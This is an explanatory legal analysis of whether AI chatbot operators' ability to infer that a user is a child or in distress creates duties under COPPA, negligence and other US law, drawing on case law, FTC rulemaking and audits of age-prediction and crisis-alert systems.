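# Does the Ability to Infer User Vulnerability Create Legal Duties for AI Developers?

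## The question, and what the law means by knowing

Many legal duties depend on what a company knew, or should have known, about the people it served. People tell AI chatbots a great deal about themselves, and the software can often estimate from a conversation that a user is probably a child or in distress. It is unsettled whether this ability changes what the companies that run chatbots owe their users. In the United States, the answer depends partly on privacy statutes, chiefly the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which restricts collecting personal information from children under 13 without parental consent. Much of the rest depends on older bodies of law, such as negligence, that judges developed long before chatbots existed.

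In a hypothetical case, an operator (the company that runs an online service) offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public. One user's account lists their age as 19. Over three weeks, the user asks for help with sixth-grade fractions and a book report, and between these requests writes about feeling hopeless. A classifier, here a program that sorts users by likely age, processes the chats and gives the user a score of 0.82 for being under 18, on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator's servers store the score, but no employee reads it or the chats. What does the operator know about this user, and what must it do?

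The evidence is too weak to say that the company knows it is talking to a child. Sixth-graders in American schools are usually 11 or 12, but the person typing could be a 19-year-old helping a younger brother. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a system of this kind for Chinese-language conversations and designed it so that a lone school word or emotional remark does not trigger an age inference. The system gives heavy weight to a school task that the speaker is personally doing and none to a mention of someone else's schooling. When the evidence is insufficient, it returns a negative result, which, as they point out, does not verify that the user is an adult. The 0.82 score concerns whether the user is under 18, but COPPA covers only children under 13, so the score could be right about a 16-year-old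 to whom COPPA does not apply.

### Levels of knowledge

American law grades knowledge, and the same database entry can count as knowledge at one grade and as nothing at another.

Actual knowledge is the most demanding standard. If a mother writes to the support desk that the account belongs to her eleven-year-old, and an employee reads the message, the operator has actual knowledge. In *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the phrase its plain meaning, holding that a person has actual knowledge of a fact only if he is aware of it. The case was about pensions, but its facts are relevant to the unread score. Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued the administrators of his retirement plans over their investments. He had three years to sue from the day he actually knew of the alleged breach. The administrators had sent him notices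 and could show that he had repeatedly visited the website that held the details, but he testified that he did not remember reviewing them. The Court held that a person does not necessarily have actual knowledge of information that he receives but does not read. A party can still prove awareness in the usual ways, such as through circumstantial evidence, and can still argue willful blindness.

A score that nobody looks at resembles an email that nobody opens, but Sulyma was one man and a company has no awareness of its own. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, observes that corporate liability still rests largely on human acts, knowledge and states of mind, so an AI system may cause harm without any person having the state of mind that a rule requires. Some US courts have treated the combined knowledge of several employees as the company's knowledge. That approach helps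 little in the invented case, where no employee knew any part of the relevant information. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, tells businesses that an operator has actual knowledge once its service asks for and receives information that lets it determine a user's age, such as the answer to "What grade are you in?" The guidance makes no exception for answers that no employee reads.

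The leading case on willful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), whose text is on FindLaw. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It chose a model sold abroad, which carried no US patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The Supreme Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. It found that Pentalpha met both requirements. The Court distinguished willful blindness from recklessness, where a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, where a person should have known of the risk but did not.

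Several state privacy laws use a related phrase, willful disregard, whose place on the scale is uncertain. Colorado imposes duties on a company that "actually knows or willfully disregards" that a user is under 18. A student report from Georgetown Law (2025) found no universally accepted definition of the term. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2024), a notice of proposed amendments, treats willful disregard as already part of actual knowledge, citing *Global-Tech*. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Now, On the Internet, Will Everyone Know if You're a Child?*, describes it as often a form of constructive knowledge, which is much easier to prove. Draft rule text from Florida's attorney general, quoted in the Georgetown report, is also closer to constructive knowledge, because its test is whether readily available facts should have prompted the company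 to question a user's age. A stored score of 0.82 seems to be such a fact, but under *Global-Tech* it would not be enough unless someone at the company suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it.

Constructive knowledge is what a reasonable person in the company's position would have known, whether or not the company knew it. A diligent employee in Sulyma's position would have opened the notices and learned where the money was, so he might well have lost if Congress had written "knew or should have known" into that deadline.

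Under some rules, knowledge does not matter. An app that teaches six-year-olds to read with cartoon animals is a service directed to children, and COPPA binds its operator whatever the operator knows about a particular user. According to the FTC's 2024 notice, such an operator must in practice presume that every user is a child.

### Ability, inference and action

People arguing about chatbots often conflate three facts. An operator may be *able* to infer a user's age. It may *have inferred* it, so that a flag or finding exists somewhere in its systems. And it may *have acted* on the inference by switching on safeguards, seeking a parent's consent or closing the account.

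*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,050 scripted experiments on five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The experiments showed that the chatbots could estimate a user's age when asked, but that none blocked a user it had identified as a child. The researchers call this "willful ignorance", but their evidence does not establish willful ignorance in the legal sense. The chatbots made the estimates because the researchers requested them, and a reply in a chat window does not show that the operator recorded an age, let alone that anyone at the company took steps to avoid learning it.

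According to The Decoder, OpenAI uses a model to predict ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as usage times, how long the account has been active and the age entered at signup. When the model flags an account as probably a minor's, ChatGPT automatically blocks certain content, including depictions of self-harm. Adults flagged by mistake can verify their age with a selfie.

The hypothetical operator has gone beyond the bare ability to infer, because its system has produced a score for this user. Whether it has inferred that the user is a minor depends on the threshold the operator chooses, above which it treats a score as a positive finding. With this score, the system marks the user as a minor if the threshold is 0.80 but not if it is 0.90.

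Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, would erase much of the difference between being able to find something out and knowing it. This is a proposal for how the law should develop. On Perrier's account a company's knowledge of a fact depends on how cheaply and how reliably its systems could establish it, and each available procedure earns a score:

*s* = 1 / (1 + *T*/*τ*) × (1 − *ε*)

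Here *T* is the expected cost of running the procedure, *τ* is a reference cost that suits the context, and *ε* is the procedure's total error rate. The company's score is that of its best available procedure, and above some threshold, which varies with the stakes and the legal standard, the company counts as knowing. For an operator whose classifier runs in milliseconds the first factor is close to 1, so nearly everything turns on the error rate. A classifier that is wrong about one user in five would earn roughly 0.8. (That is a different quantity from the 0.82 in the invented case, which is the classifier's confidence about a single user.)

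The proposal fits constructive knowledge fairly well, since a reasonable company would presumably run a cheap, accurate check, but it fits actual knowledge badly. Sulyma could have reached the plan documents through a website he was already visiting, and the Court still refused to equate access with awareness. Perrier also suggests that skipping an inexpensive query could support a finding of willful blindness. Under *Global-Tech*, skipping the query would at most prove deliberate avoidance, and a plaintiff would still have to show that someone at the company already believed the fact was highly probable.

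### Where a duty could come from

A company that knows a user is a child has a legal duty to act only if some body of law attaches a duty to that knowledge. Privacy statutes impose duties about data. Where COPPA applies, the operator must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission's (2025) amendments, which have a general compliance date of April 22, 2026, keep that structure. Colorado's statute also requires reasonable care to avoid any heightened risk of harm to minors from the service. Negligence law requires reasonable care toward people whom a company's conduct might foreseeably injure. Product liability law makes sellers liable for injuries from defective designs or missing warnings, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that US suits against AI companies over alleged mental health harms mainly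 use this theory. Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive practices, so a company that promises to remove child users and does not may be liable.

Which of these applies is important when a user feels hopeless. COPPA could require the operator to contact a parent about data collection. Its consent rules don't cover how a chatbot should respond to despair, so a claim about that would have to rest on other law, most likely negligence or product liability.

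### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

News reports about lawsuits often make it unclear what a court has decided. A civil case begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's allegations but does not establish whether they are true.

The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss or, in California and some other state courts, a demurrer. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. If the claim survives, the court has held that facts like these, if proved, could make the defendant liable. Neither ruling decides whether the events happened.

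The parties then exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants only if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. In Sulyma's case, the trial judge granted summary judgment to the plan administrators, but the appeals court reversed because his testimony created a dispute about when he gained actual knowledge. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court. None of these rulings decided whether the administrators had invested badly.

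A settlement ends a case by agreement, usually without an admission of fault. SEB settled with Sunbeam, the American company that had resold the copied fryers, but still had to prove its case against Pentalpha at trial. Settlements with regulators also leave allegations unproven. According to Figueira and colleagues, the FTC alleged in its 2019 settlement with Google over YouTube that the company was aware of child users and failed to remove them; because the case settled, this allegation was not tested at trial.

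A verdict is a jury's finding on the evidence at trial. It binds the parties, subject to appeal, but precedent for other courts comes from appellate opinions. In *Global-Tech*, a dispute between two makers of kitchen appliances, the jury found for SEB. The Supreme Court upheld that result but rejected the legal test the appeals court had used to reach it. The FTC's 2024 notice about children's privacy quotes the Court's remark in that opinion that people who blind themselves to direct proof of a fact in effect know it.

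### The argument under test

The case for a duty runs like this:

1. The developer can infer from a conversation that a user is vulnerable, for example a child or a person in distress.
2. That ability amounts to knowledge of the vulnerability, or makes harm to the user foreseeable.
3. Knowledge or foreseeability triggers a legal duty toward the user.
4. So the developer has a duty.

The first premise is a factual claim, and it is much stronger when a user states an age than when the chatbot has only hints to go on. The second premise raises a harder problem, because its "or" joins two separate arguments. The test under statutes such as COPPA is knowledge, while the test in negligence is what a reasonable person would have anticipated. Showing that harm was foreseeable therefore does not establish actual knowledge under COPPA. Proving knowledge of a child's age under COPPA establishes duties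 about that child's data, which may have little to do with the injury in a negligence suit.

Under COPPA, the dispute is over premise 2. The statute imposes a duty on operators of general-audience services if they have actual knowledge. But the FTC has repeatedly declined to extend the rule to constructive knowledge, and under its guidance these operators need not investigate their users' ages. Under state laws with a willful disregard standard, the dispute is over how strong the signs of a user's age must be before ignoring them counts as willful disregard.

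Premise 2 is easier to satisfy in negligence, because foreseeability does not require that anyone at the company was aware of this particular user. The main dispute is over premise 3, specifically whether courts will recognize a duty to protect users from the foreseeable harm and what it would require companies to do. Product liability raises a similar dispute about what counts as a defect. Petrin notes that even strict product liability includes elements of foreseeability, and a plaintiff would still have to persuade a court that a chatbot is defective if it can detect a vulnerable user and does not respond.

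In consumer protection law, a company's own promises can make premise 2 relevant again. Perplexity's privacy policy, which Figueira and colleagues quote, commits it to reasonable efforts to delete a child's data "if we become aware" that it has collected any. Applying that promise raises the same question of whether a score that no one has read makes the company aware.

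## What chatbots and their operators can infer about a user

Whether Perplexity "becomes aware" of a child depends partly on where signs that a user is a child appear. A chatbot can state a user's age in a reply, because the model that writes the reply processes the whole conversation. The operator can also run a classifier over its accounts and store a score or label for each one, or estimate how many of its users are minors without identifying any of them. These inferences may be unconnected and may disagree.

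*ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that test users were minors, and even gave the right age, but their accounts never switched to the version for teenagers. The testers had registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then written as young adolescents about locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, and in some they said outright that they were 13. They could not see why the accounts didn't switch. OpenAI's classifier may have produced a score below its threshold, or it may need more than a week of activity.

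### Age in a chatbot's replies

The most detailed evidence about replies comes from the audit by Figueira and colleagues, who ran their 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. They wrote prompts for invented users aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match, and added teenagers and adults for comparison. Explicit prompts gave an age, a birthday or a school grade. Implicit prompts contained only hints. For example, the 7-year-old asked how many cents two dimes and three pennies make, and the 11-year-old asked for a fact about single-celled organisms for a science project. After each of these prompts, a script asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. Each chat ended with a request for a short poem about dogs, to check whether the chatbot had blocked the user.

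Some chats contained a single prompt from the library, and others contained six hints followed by five explicit statements. For the child users, any guess under 13 counted as correct.

| Age of the invented user | Correct after one hint | Correct after six hints | Correct after one explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 7 | 16% | 47% | 92% |
| 9 | 6% | 47% | 95% |
| 11 | 3% | 7% | 96% |
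| All four | 19% | 42% | 93% |

In the longer chats, accuracy on explicit statements rose to 99%. Accuracy on hints varied widely by age, which the overall figures don't show. After six hints, the chatbots recognized the 11-year-old as a child in only one of 15 chats, and 11 is the tested age closest to COPPA's limit. Misspellings in the younger children's prompts probably explain some of the difference.

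Refusals also lowered the scores, because they counted as wrong answers. The chatbots gave an age after 46% of the single childlike hints, compared with 61–73% of the prompts from teenagers and adults. Figueira and colleagues suspect that the chatbots' design makes them evasive about children, but a model that assumes its user is an adult until the evidence is strong would also produce much the same pattern. In one chat, ChatGPT worked out from a July 2020 birthday that the user was five, then said it was joking and that the user was 16, because the year was 2026. That looks more like bad arithmetic than evasion. Meta AI used emojis and slang with the child users well before it guessed that they were children, but it may have been matching the style of their messages.

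In the 720 experiments with child users, no chatbot blocked the user. Two replies suggested talking to a trusted adult, but neither mentioned parental consent.

No real children took part in the audit. The researchers built the prompts from school standards and media ratings, and a real child might reveal more or less over months of use. The researchers also used the chatbots without logging in, so a classifier that relies on account history would have had no data to use. The audit is therefore weak evidence about what operators can detect across accounts.

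Figueira and colleagues also built their own chatbot on Google's Gemini 3 model. They instructed it to keep a running estimate of the user's age, to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13, and to report its estimate, confidence and reasoning to an administrator. It blocked the user in 59 of 60 chats with a single explicit statement, but in only 6 of 72 with a single hint. In the longer chats, it stopped every child user before the fourth age check, when it had received only hints. The commercial chatbots had rarely identified the 11-year-old after twice as many hints. This suggests that what a chatbot detects depends heavily on what its operator tells it to look for. The report to an administrator also turns a remark in a chat into a record the company holds.

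### Detectors built for the purpose

Zhang and colleagues built a Chinese-language system to detect minors (here, anyone under 18) from text. They assembled 8,328 synthetic conversations and tested the system on 1,665 of them, half from minors and half from adults. None of the test conversations stated an age. The system found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers it labeled as minors were minors. The same underlying model with an ordinary prompt found 88% of the minors, but only 83% of the speakers it labeled as minors were minors. The purpose-built system's main advantage was that it mistook fewer adults for minors.

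These results look far better than the commercial chatbots' 42%, but the Chinese test also gives credit for recognizing a 16-year-old. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic dialogues do not establish how the system would perform on a real platform. They also asked 50 adult volunteers to judge 40 conversations, chosen to include many difficult ones. The volunteers judged 72.6% correctly overall, but only 54.8% of those designed as boundary cases, barely better than chance. Some conversations may not contain enough information for anyone to tell.

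Young children often talk to AI products instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) gave recordings of American children aged about 5 to 11 to general-purpose models that process sound directly, and asked whether the speaker was over 13. The share of valid responses that wrongly said yes varied with the model and the recording. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview had both the lowest rate, 2.5% with clips of about 30 seconds, and the highest, 42.5% when the researchers cut the clips to about six seconds.

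The sound of a user's voice helps a model estimate the user's age. When given transcripts of the 30-second clips instead of the audio, Gemini and GPT-4o each judged more than half of the children to be over 13. Many voice products still transcribe speech before passing it to a model, so the model never receives this information.

Error rates also depend on how a product treats a refusal. The 42.5% figure leaves out the many cases in which the model gave no usable answer. The error rate would be 14.7% if a product treated the user as a child in all of those cases, and 80.1% if it treated the user as an adult. Repeated checks also raise the chance of at least one error. In a test with background noise, Gemini was wrong in 6.1% of its responses, but over 27 attempts per child it placed 68% of the children above 13 at least once.

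In the study, a faulty software library garbled the recordings before they reached Gemini, and no error message appeared. Gemini still returned confident age estimates, which averaged 37 for children whose average age was seven. An age estimate stored in a company's database could therefore have no connection to anything the user said.

Stewart and colleagues tested no adult speakers, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly. They also tested only one component, but a deployed product might combine a judgment about speech with account history or identity checks.

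### How OpenAI's age prediction works

OpenAI began rolling out an account-level system of this kind on January 20, 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including activity times, account age, the age entered at signup and usage patterns over time. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. What people write can therefore affect the label on their account, although OpenAI does not explain how much weight it gives to an explicit statement such as "I'm 13."

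Since August 2026, ChatGPT has applied its protections to flagged accounts as a package, the teen version described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version shows no ads and limits content such as graphic violence, romantic and violent role play, and the promotion of extreme dieting. The account stays open, and a user who was using the adult version receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

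Adults mistakenly flagged as minors can verify their age with a selfie through Persona, an outside identity-verification company, which may ask for a government ID in some countries. Persona deletes the image within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the image. After a user verifies, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Until then the prediction can change, so an account that OpenAI has long treated as an adult's may suddenly move to the teen version.

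ChatGPT's terms exclude children under 13, but OpenAI's description of age prediction has no separate category for them. As described, the system would treat a flagged 10-year-old the same as a flagged 17-year-old.

OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement and help page that the system makes mistakes, but gives no error rate. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder and Sherwood News. The figure emerged during a dispute over a planned adult mode, and OpenAI has continued to adjust the system. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had also put some adults in teen mode after the rollout, but user complaints do not show how often this happens. The accounts that never switched in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test are also too few to give an error rate.

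Other developers disclose less. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, has announced that it estimates users' ages internally to keep under-18s away from unsuitable content. Figueira and colleagues note that neither Character.AI nor OpenAI has said whether its system also looks for children under 13. Stewart and colleagues list Meta among the developers that build age prediction into their products. Google allows children under 13 to use Gemini through accounts that a parent supervises, so it has a better source than inference for those users' ages. Child-safety experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* wanted OpenAI to be more open about how its safety mechanisms work.

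According to The Decoder, ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18. If the 12% error rate applied to all of them, OpenAI would be treating about 12 million minors as adults, but this estimate doesn't identify their accounts. An operator can also learn how widely minors use a chatbot from surveys, without examining any accounts. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 survey, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT as a chatbot they had used.

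### Detecting distress

Operators can look for signs that a user is suicidal or delusional in the same two places, the reply and the account. The model may recognize a crisis and suggest a hotline in its reply. A separate classifier can scan conversations and trigger an action outside the chat, such as a message to a parent. Unlike age, distress can change within hours, so even a correct alert may be useless if it arrives three days late.

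OpenAI offers alerts to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when its systems detect signs that the teenager is in acute distress. The alerts originally covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders in August 2026. While still planning age prediction, OpenAI also said it might involve the police in rare cases of acute distress among minors.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested both kinds of detection. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. On teen accounts after the teen features launched in August, ChatGPT referred the user to a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource for 74% of the 201. The rate was 88% for suicide and self-harm. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 64% before the launch to 32% after it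 for psychosis, and from 63% to 3% for depression. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds, so the teen features are not necessarily responsible for the declines. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of them needed one.

In one conversation, a tester told ChatGPT that they had not slept for three days, were hearing voices and were receiving secret messages. ChatGPT expressed concern. The tester then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget everything. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but it still recommended talking to an adult. ChatGPT's memory feature carries information from one chat to the next, and deleting the disclosures from it does not show what OpenAI's own systems had recorded.

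The alerts performed worse than the replies. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's, and held conversations of up to an hour that included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert. Two accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts, although 792 of their prompts warranted a crisis resource. One alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. The two sent after the launch arrived within an hour.

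The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This could explain why some of the new accounts produced no alerts, but testers had linked others for longer. The institute's explanation fits the results, though four alerts are limited evidence. Faster alerts are evidently feasible, because in the institute's tests of mental-health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The institute gets part of its funding from industry, including makers of products it evaluates.

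For other general-purpose chatbots, the evidence is mostly about how they reply to users. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and found that they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. In the accompanying announcement, Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organization, reported systematic failures with other conditions, including eating disorders, mania and psychosis. A chatbot that responds only to explicit statements will miss a user whose delusions emerge gradually. These tests cannot show whether Anthropic, Google or Meta also runs classifiers over whole accounts.

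### What a flag means

When the people a detector looks for are rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if the detector is good. Consider a hypothetical service with 1,000,000 accounts, 20,000 (2%) of which belong to children under 13. At a loose threshold, its detector catches 16,000 of the children's accounts (80%) but wrongly flags 49,000 of the others (5%). At a stricter threshold, it wrongly flags only 980 accounts (0.1%) but catches only 8,000 of the children's (40%).

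| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Children flagged | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 49,000 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 25% | about 89% |
| Children missed | 4,000 | 12,000 |

The users and the classifier can be the same in both columns. The operator's choice of threshold determines whether "flagged as a child" means "probably not a child, but worth a precaution" or "almost certainly a child." Whether either flag would count as legal knowledge is a separate question. A loose threshold makes sense if the consequence is mild and easy to reverse, such as a content filter, but much less sense if the operator closes the account. OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the safer experience when it is unsure about a user's age leans toward a loose threshold, which will predictably put some adults in teen mode.

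The same arithmetic applies to published test results. When Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged a user as a minor, it was right 94% of the time, but half of the test conversations came from minors. The reported figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. If only one conversation in ten came from a minor and the error rates stayed the same, about 62% of its flags would be right. The adults in the test were deliberately hard to tell from minors, so the detector might wrongly flag fewer ordinary adults.

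The same correction applies to a raw score. Suppose the classifier behind the 0.82 in the earlier hypothetical was calibrated on equal numbers of minors and adults. On that test set, 0.82 means odds of 0.82 to 0.18, or about 4.6 to 1, that the user is a minor. If only one real user in ten is a minor, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 4.6 by 1/9 gives odds of about 0.51 to 1, or a probability of 34%, although the operator's database would still show 0.82.

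Repeated checks add errors. If the strict detector ran every week and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of the other users at least once in a year, as many as the loose one does in a single pass. The real figure would be lower because the detector would wrongly flag some of the same people repeatedly. An adult with a teenager's habits, for example, will look like a teenager every week.

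An operator that has measured its detector's error rates can still estimate the number of children using its service quite well. At the loose threshold, the detector flags 65,000 accounts. If there were no children, it would flag 5% of 1,000,000, or 50,000. Each child raises the expected number of flags by 0.75, the difference between the 80% and 5% rates, so the number of children is (65,000 − 50,000) / 0.75 = 20,000. The operator would know how many children use its service, even though three-quarters of the flagged accounts would not belong to children.

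## Actual knowledge of a child's age under COPPA

COPPA applies to services directed to children regardless of what their operators know, but it applies to general-audience services, those not directed to children, only if the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. So an estimate that 20,000 of a service's million users are under 13 has different consequences from a finding about one particular child. Congress left the details to the FTC, which writes and enforces the COPPA Rule (Rijo, *Explaining COPPA*, 2026).

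### The two routes

To decide whether a service is directed to children, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) weighs all the circumstances, including the service's intended and actual audiences. Its 2025 amendments added examples of the evidence it may consider: marketing plans, statements to consumers or business partners, user reviews, and the ages of people who use similar services. Industry groups objected that the last two would in effect introduce a constructive knowledge standard, since the FTC could judge an operator on information the operator had never looked at. The FTC adopted them anyway, replying that operators need not monitor all such information and that it might give some of it little weight.

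The estimate of 20,000 children is evidence about the audience, so it is relevant to this route, but it would be weak evidence for a general-purpose assistant whose users are 98% teenagers and adults. The FTC considered a formal exemption for services whose own analysis shows few child users. One industry self-regulatory program argued that the exemption would let operators study their audiences without fear of creating evidence against themselves. Most commenters who addressed the exemption opposed it, and the FTC dropped it.

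The FTC calls a service "mixed audience" if it is directed to children but they are not its main audience. A homework chatbot promoted to both fifth-graders and high school students might qualify. Operators of mixed audience services may sort visitors by age and apply COPPA's protections only to those identified as under 13.

A chatbot for the general public normally comes under COPPA only if its operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child. The FTC describes this test as knowing that "a user is a child", and the duties that follow make little sense unless the operator knows whose parent to contact. This suggests that it is not enough for an operator to know that 20,000 of its users are children without knowing which ones, although one could argue that such an operator does know it is collecting data from children.

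### What the operator must then do

The operator must notify parents of what information it collects and how it uses it, and must get their consent before collecting, using or disclosing it. Accepted ways to verify consent include using a payment card, matching the parent's face to a government ID, and asking questions too hard for a 12-year-old in the household to answer. The parent can review the child's information, have the operator delete it and refuse further collection, in which case the operator may end the child's access. An operator may not make a child disclose more than an activity reasonably requires, even if the parent agrees.

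In a chatbot with user accounts, much of what a child types probably counts as personal information, which can include a remark about a favorite toy. The definition includes information about the child or the parents that the operator collects from the child and combines with an identifier, such as an email address.

The 2025 amendments require an operator to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to another company for training AI. Training its own models on a child's chats is not such a disclosure, so the ordinary consent rules apply, and the notice to parents must describe the use. Under the amendments, an operator may keep a child's information only as long as it reasonably needs it for the stated purposes, and never indefinitely. An exception for voice products lets an operator process a recording of a child's request without consent if it collects no other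 personal information, uses the recording only to respond, and deletes it immediately. An assistant that saves recordings to a child's account would not qualify for this exception.

COPPA protects only children under 13. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce it, and parents and children cannot sue under it. In 2018, for example, New York's attorney general announced a COPPA settlement with Oath, formerly AOL. Davis Polk's *FTC Prioritizes COPPA Enforcement New Compliance Obligations Take Effect* quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March 2026 that the agency was "willing and eager" to enforce the amended rule.

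### How the FTC reads "actual knowledge"

The COPPA Rule does not define actual knowledge, so operators have to infer its meaning from the FTC's explanations and enforcement. When the FTC issued the first version of the rule in 1999, it gave the example of an operator that learns a child's age or grade at registration. It also warned that it would look closely at sites that avoided asking for an age but asked an equivalent question, such as whether the visitor was in elementary school, middle school, high school or college. For services that give children email accounts, it referred to "registration or other information" that reveals the user to be a child. A remark typed into a chat could be "other information", although the FTC was writing about email accounts.

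In these examples the operator has received an answer or some other direct sign of age. Some lawmakers and advocacy groups wanted the rule to also cover operators that should have known they had child users, a standard called constructive knowledge. According to National Law Review's *FTC Approves NPR Updating COPPA Rule*, the FTC refused when it proposed the latest amendments, saying it had no statutory authority to make the change. The words "actual knowledge" are in the statute, and an agency cannot replace them by regulation. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, agreed, arguing that Congress had deliberately chosen actual over constructive knowledge, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to FTC on Proposed Update to the COPPA Rule* welcomed the decision. Congress would therefore have to adopt a constructive-knowledge test itself, and members have introduced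 bills to change the standard.

Eleven advocacy groups, including the Center for Digital Democracy (2024) and Fairplay, made a narrower request for the FTC to state that an operator has actual knowledge when a child's messages to a chatbot indicate that the child is under 13. The FTC had already said in its proposal that the consent requirement applies to features that let a child communicate with a chatbot.

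The groups posed as a 10-year-old and gave an age and a home address to ChatGPT and to My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. Both chatbots continued the conversation, and ChatGPT advised the supposed child to stay safe, "especially since you're only 10." These tests are from 2024, before OpenAI introduced age prediction, and they do not show what the companies recorded.

The groups argued that actual knowledge does not require a human to know anything. Besides the 1999 examples, they relied on FTC complaints against Yelp, Epic Games and YouTube. They acknowledged that the YouTube complaint concerned automated identification of videos for children, not child users.

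The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not adopt the clarification, and actual knowledge is not among the definitions it lists as changed in its 2025 notice. But a passage about advertising in the same notice supports the groups' argument. Companies that trade in advertising data often attach a flag to information associated with a child. The FTC wrote that a company receiving such a flag is directly liable because it has actual knowledge that the user is a child. Advertising systems process huge numbers of these flags automatically, so the FTC almost certainly did not mean that a company has actual knowledge only if an employee reads the flag.

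### The February 2026 policy statement

Checking a user's age can break the COPPA rule. A child's photograph is personal information, so an operator that asks for a selfie to estimate age may collect a child's data before any parent has consented. During the 2025 rulemaking, Google asked the FTC for an exception for this situation, and the FTC answered that it had not proposed one.

In February 2026 it offered a substitute. In the FTC's *COPPA – Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting the Adoption of Age-Verification Technology*, the agency promises not to take action under the COPPA Rule against general-audience and mixed-audience operators that collect, use or disclose personal information without parental consent in order to determine a user's age. An operator gets the benefit of this promise only if it:

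- uses and discloses the information for no other purpose;
- shares it only with third parties that it has taken reasonable steps to vet and that promise in writing to protect it and delete it promptly;
- deletes the information promptly once it has served its purpose;
- explains the collection clearly in its privacy policy;
- keeps the information reasonably secure; and
- takes reasonable steps to check that the method is likely to give reasonably accurate results.

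The operator must also comply with the rest of the COPPA Rule in handling children's information.

Two footnotes matter more for chatbots than the promise. In one, the FTC defines age verification to include tools that "infer a user's likely age or age range based on various signals", which describes systems like OpenAI's. In the other, the FTC notes that a general-audience operator may gain actual knowledge that a user is a child by using such a mechanism. The operator would have that knowledge, for example, if the mechanism "identified a user as 11 years old". The FTC adds that operators can acquire actual knowledge by other means too.

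Together, the footnotes mean that age inference can trigger COPPA's duties. The promise does not protect an operator that learns a user is 11 and carries on as before. Once it learns the user's age, the operator needs a parent's consent to keep collecting the child's information.

The conditions fit a selfie better than a conversation. An operator collects a selfie to determine age and can then delete it, but it collects chat messages to answer them and may want to keep them for the user's history or to improve its models. The promise would seem to cover running an age classifier over those messages, but not the other uses. It is also unclear whether the operator must promptly delete the resulting label. If it deletes every record that the user is a child, it cannot keep treating the user as one. The FTC's 2025 notice supports keeping the label, because it rejects the idea that keeping a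 record that a user is 12 would violate the rule. Using the label to switch on protections also fits the purpose of age verification as the FTC describes it, but reusing it for marketing does not.

The policy statement creates no legal rights, and the FTC can withdraw it. It describes how the FTC will use its own discretion, so it does not bar a state attorney general from suing.

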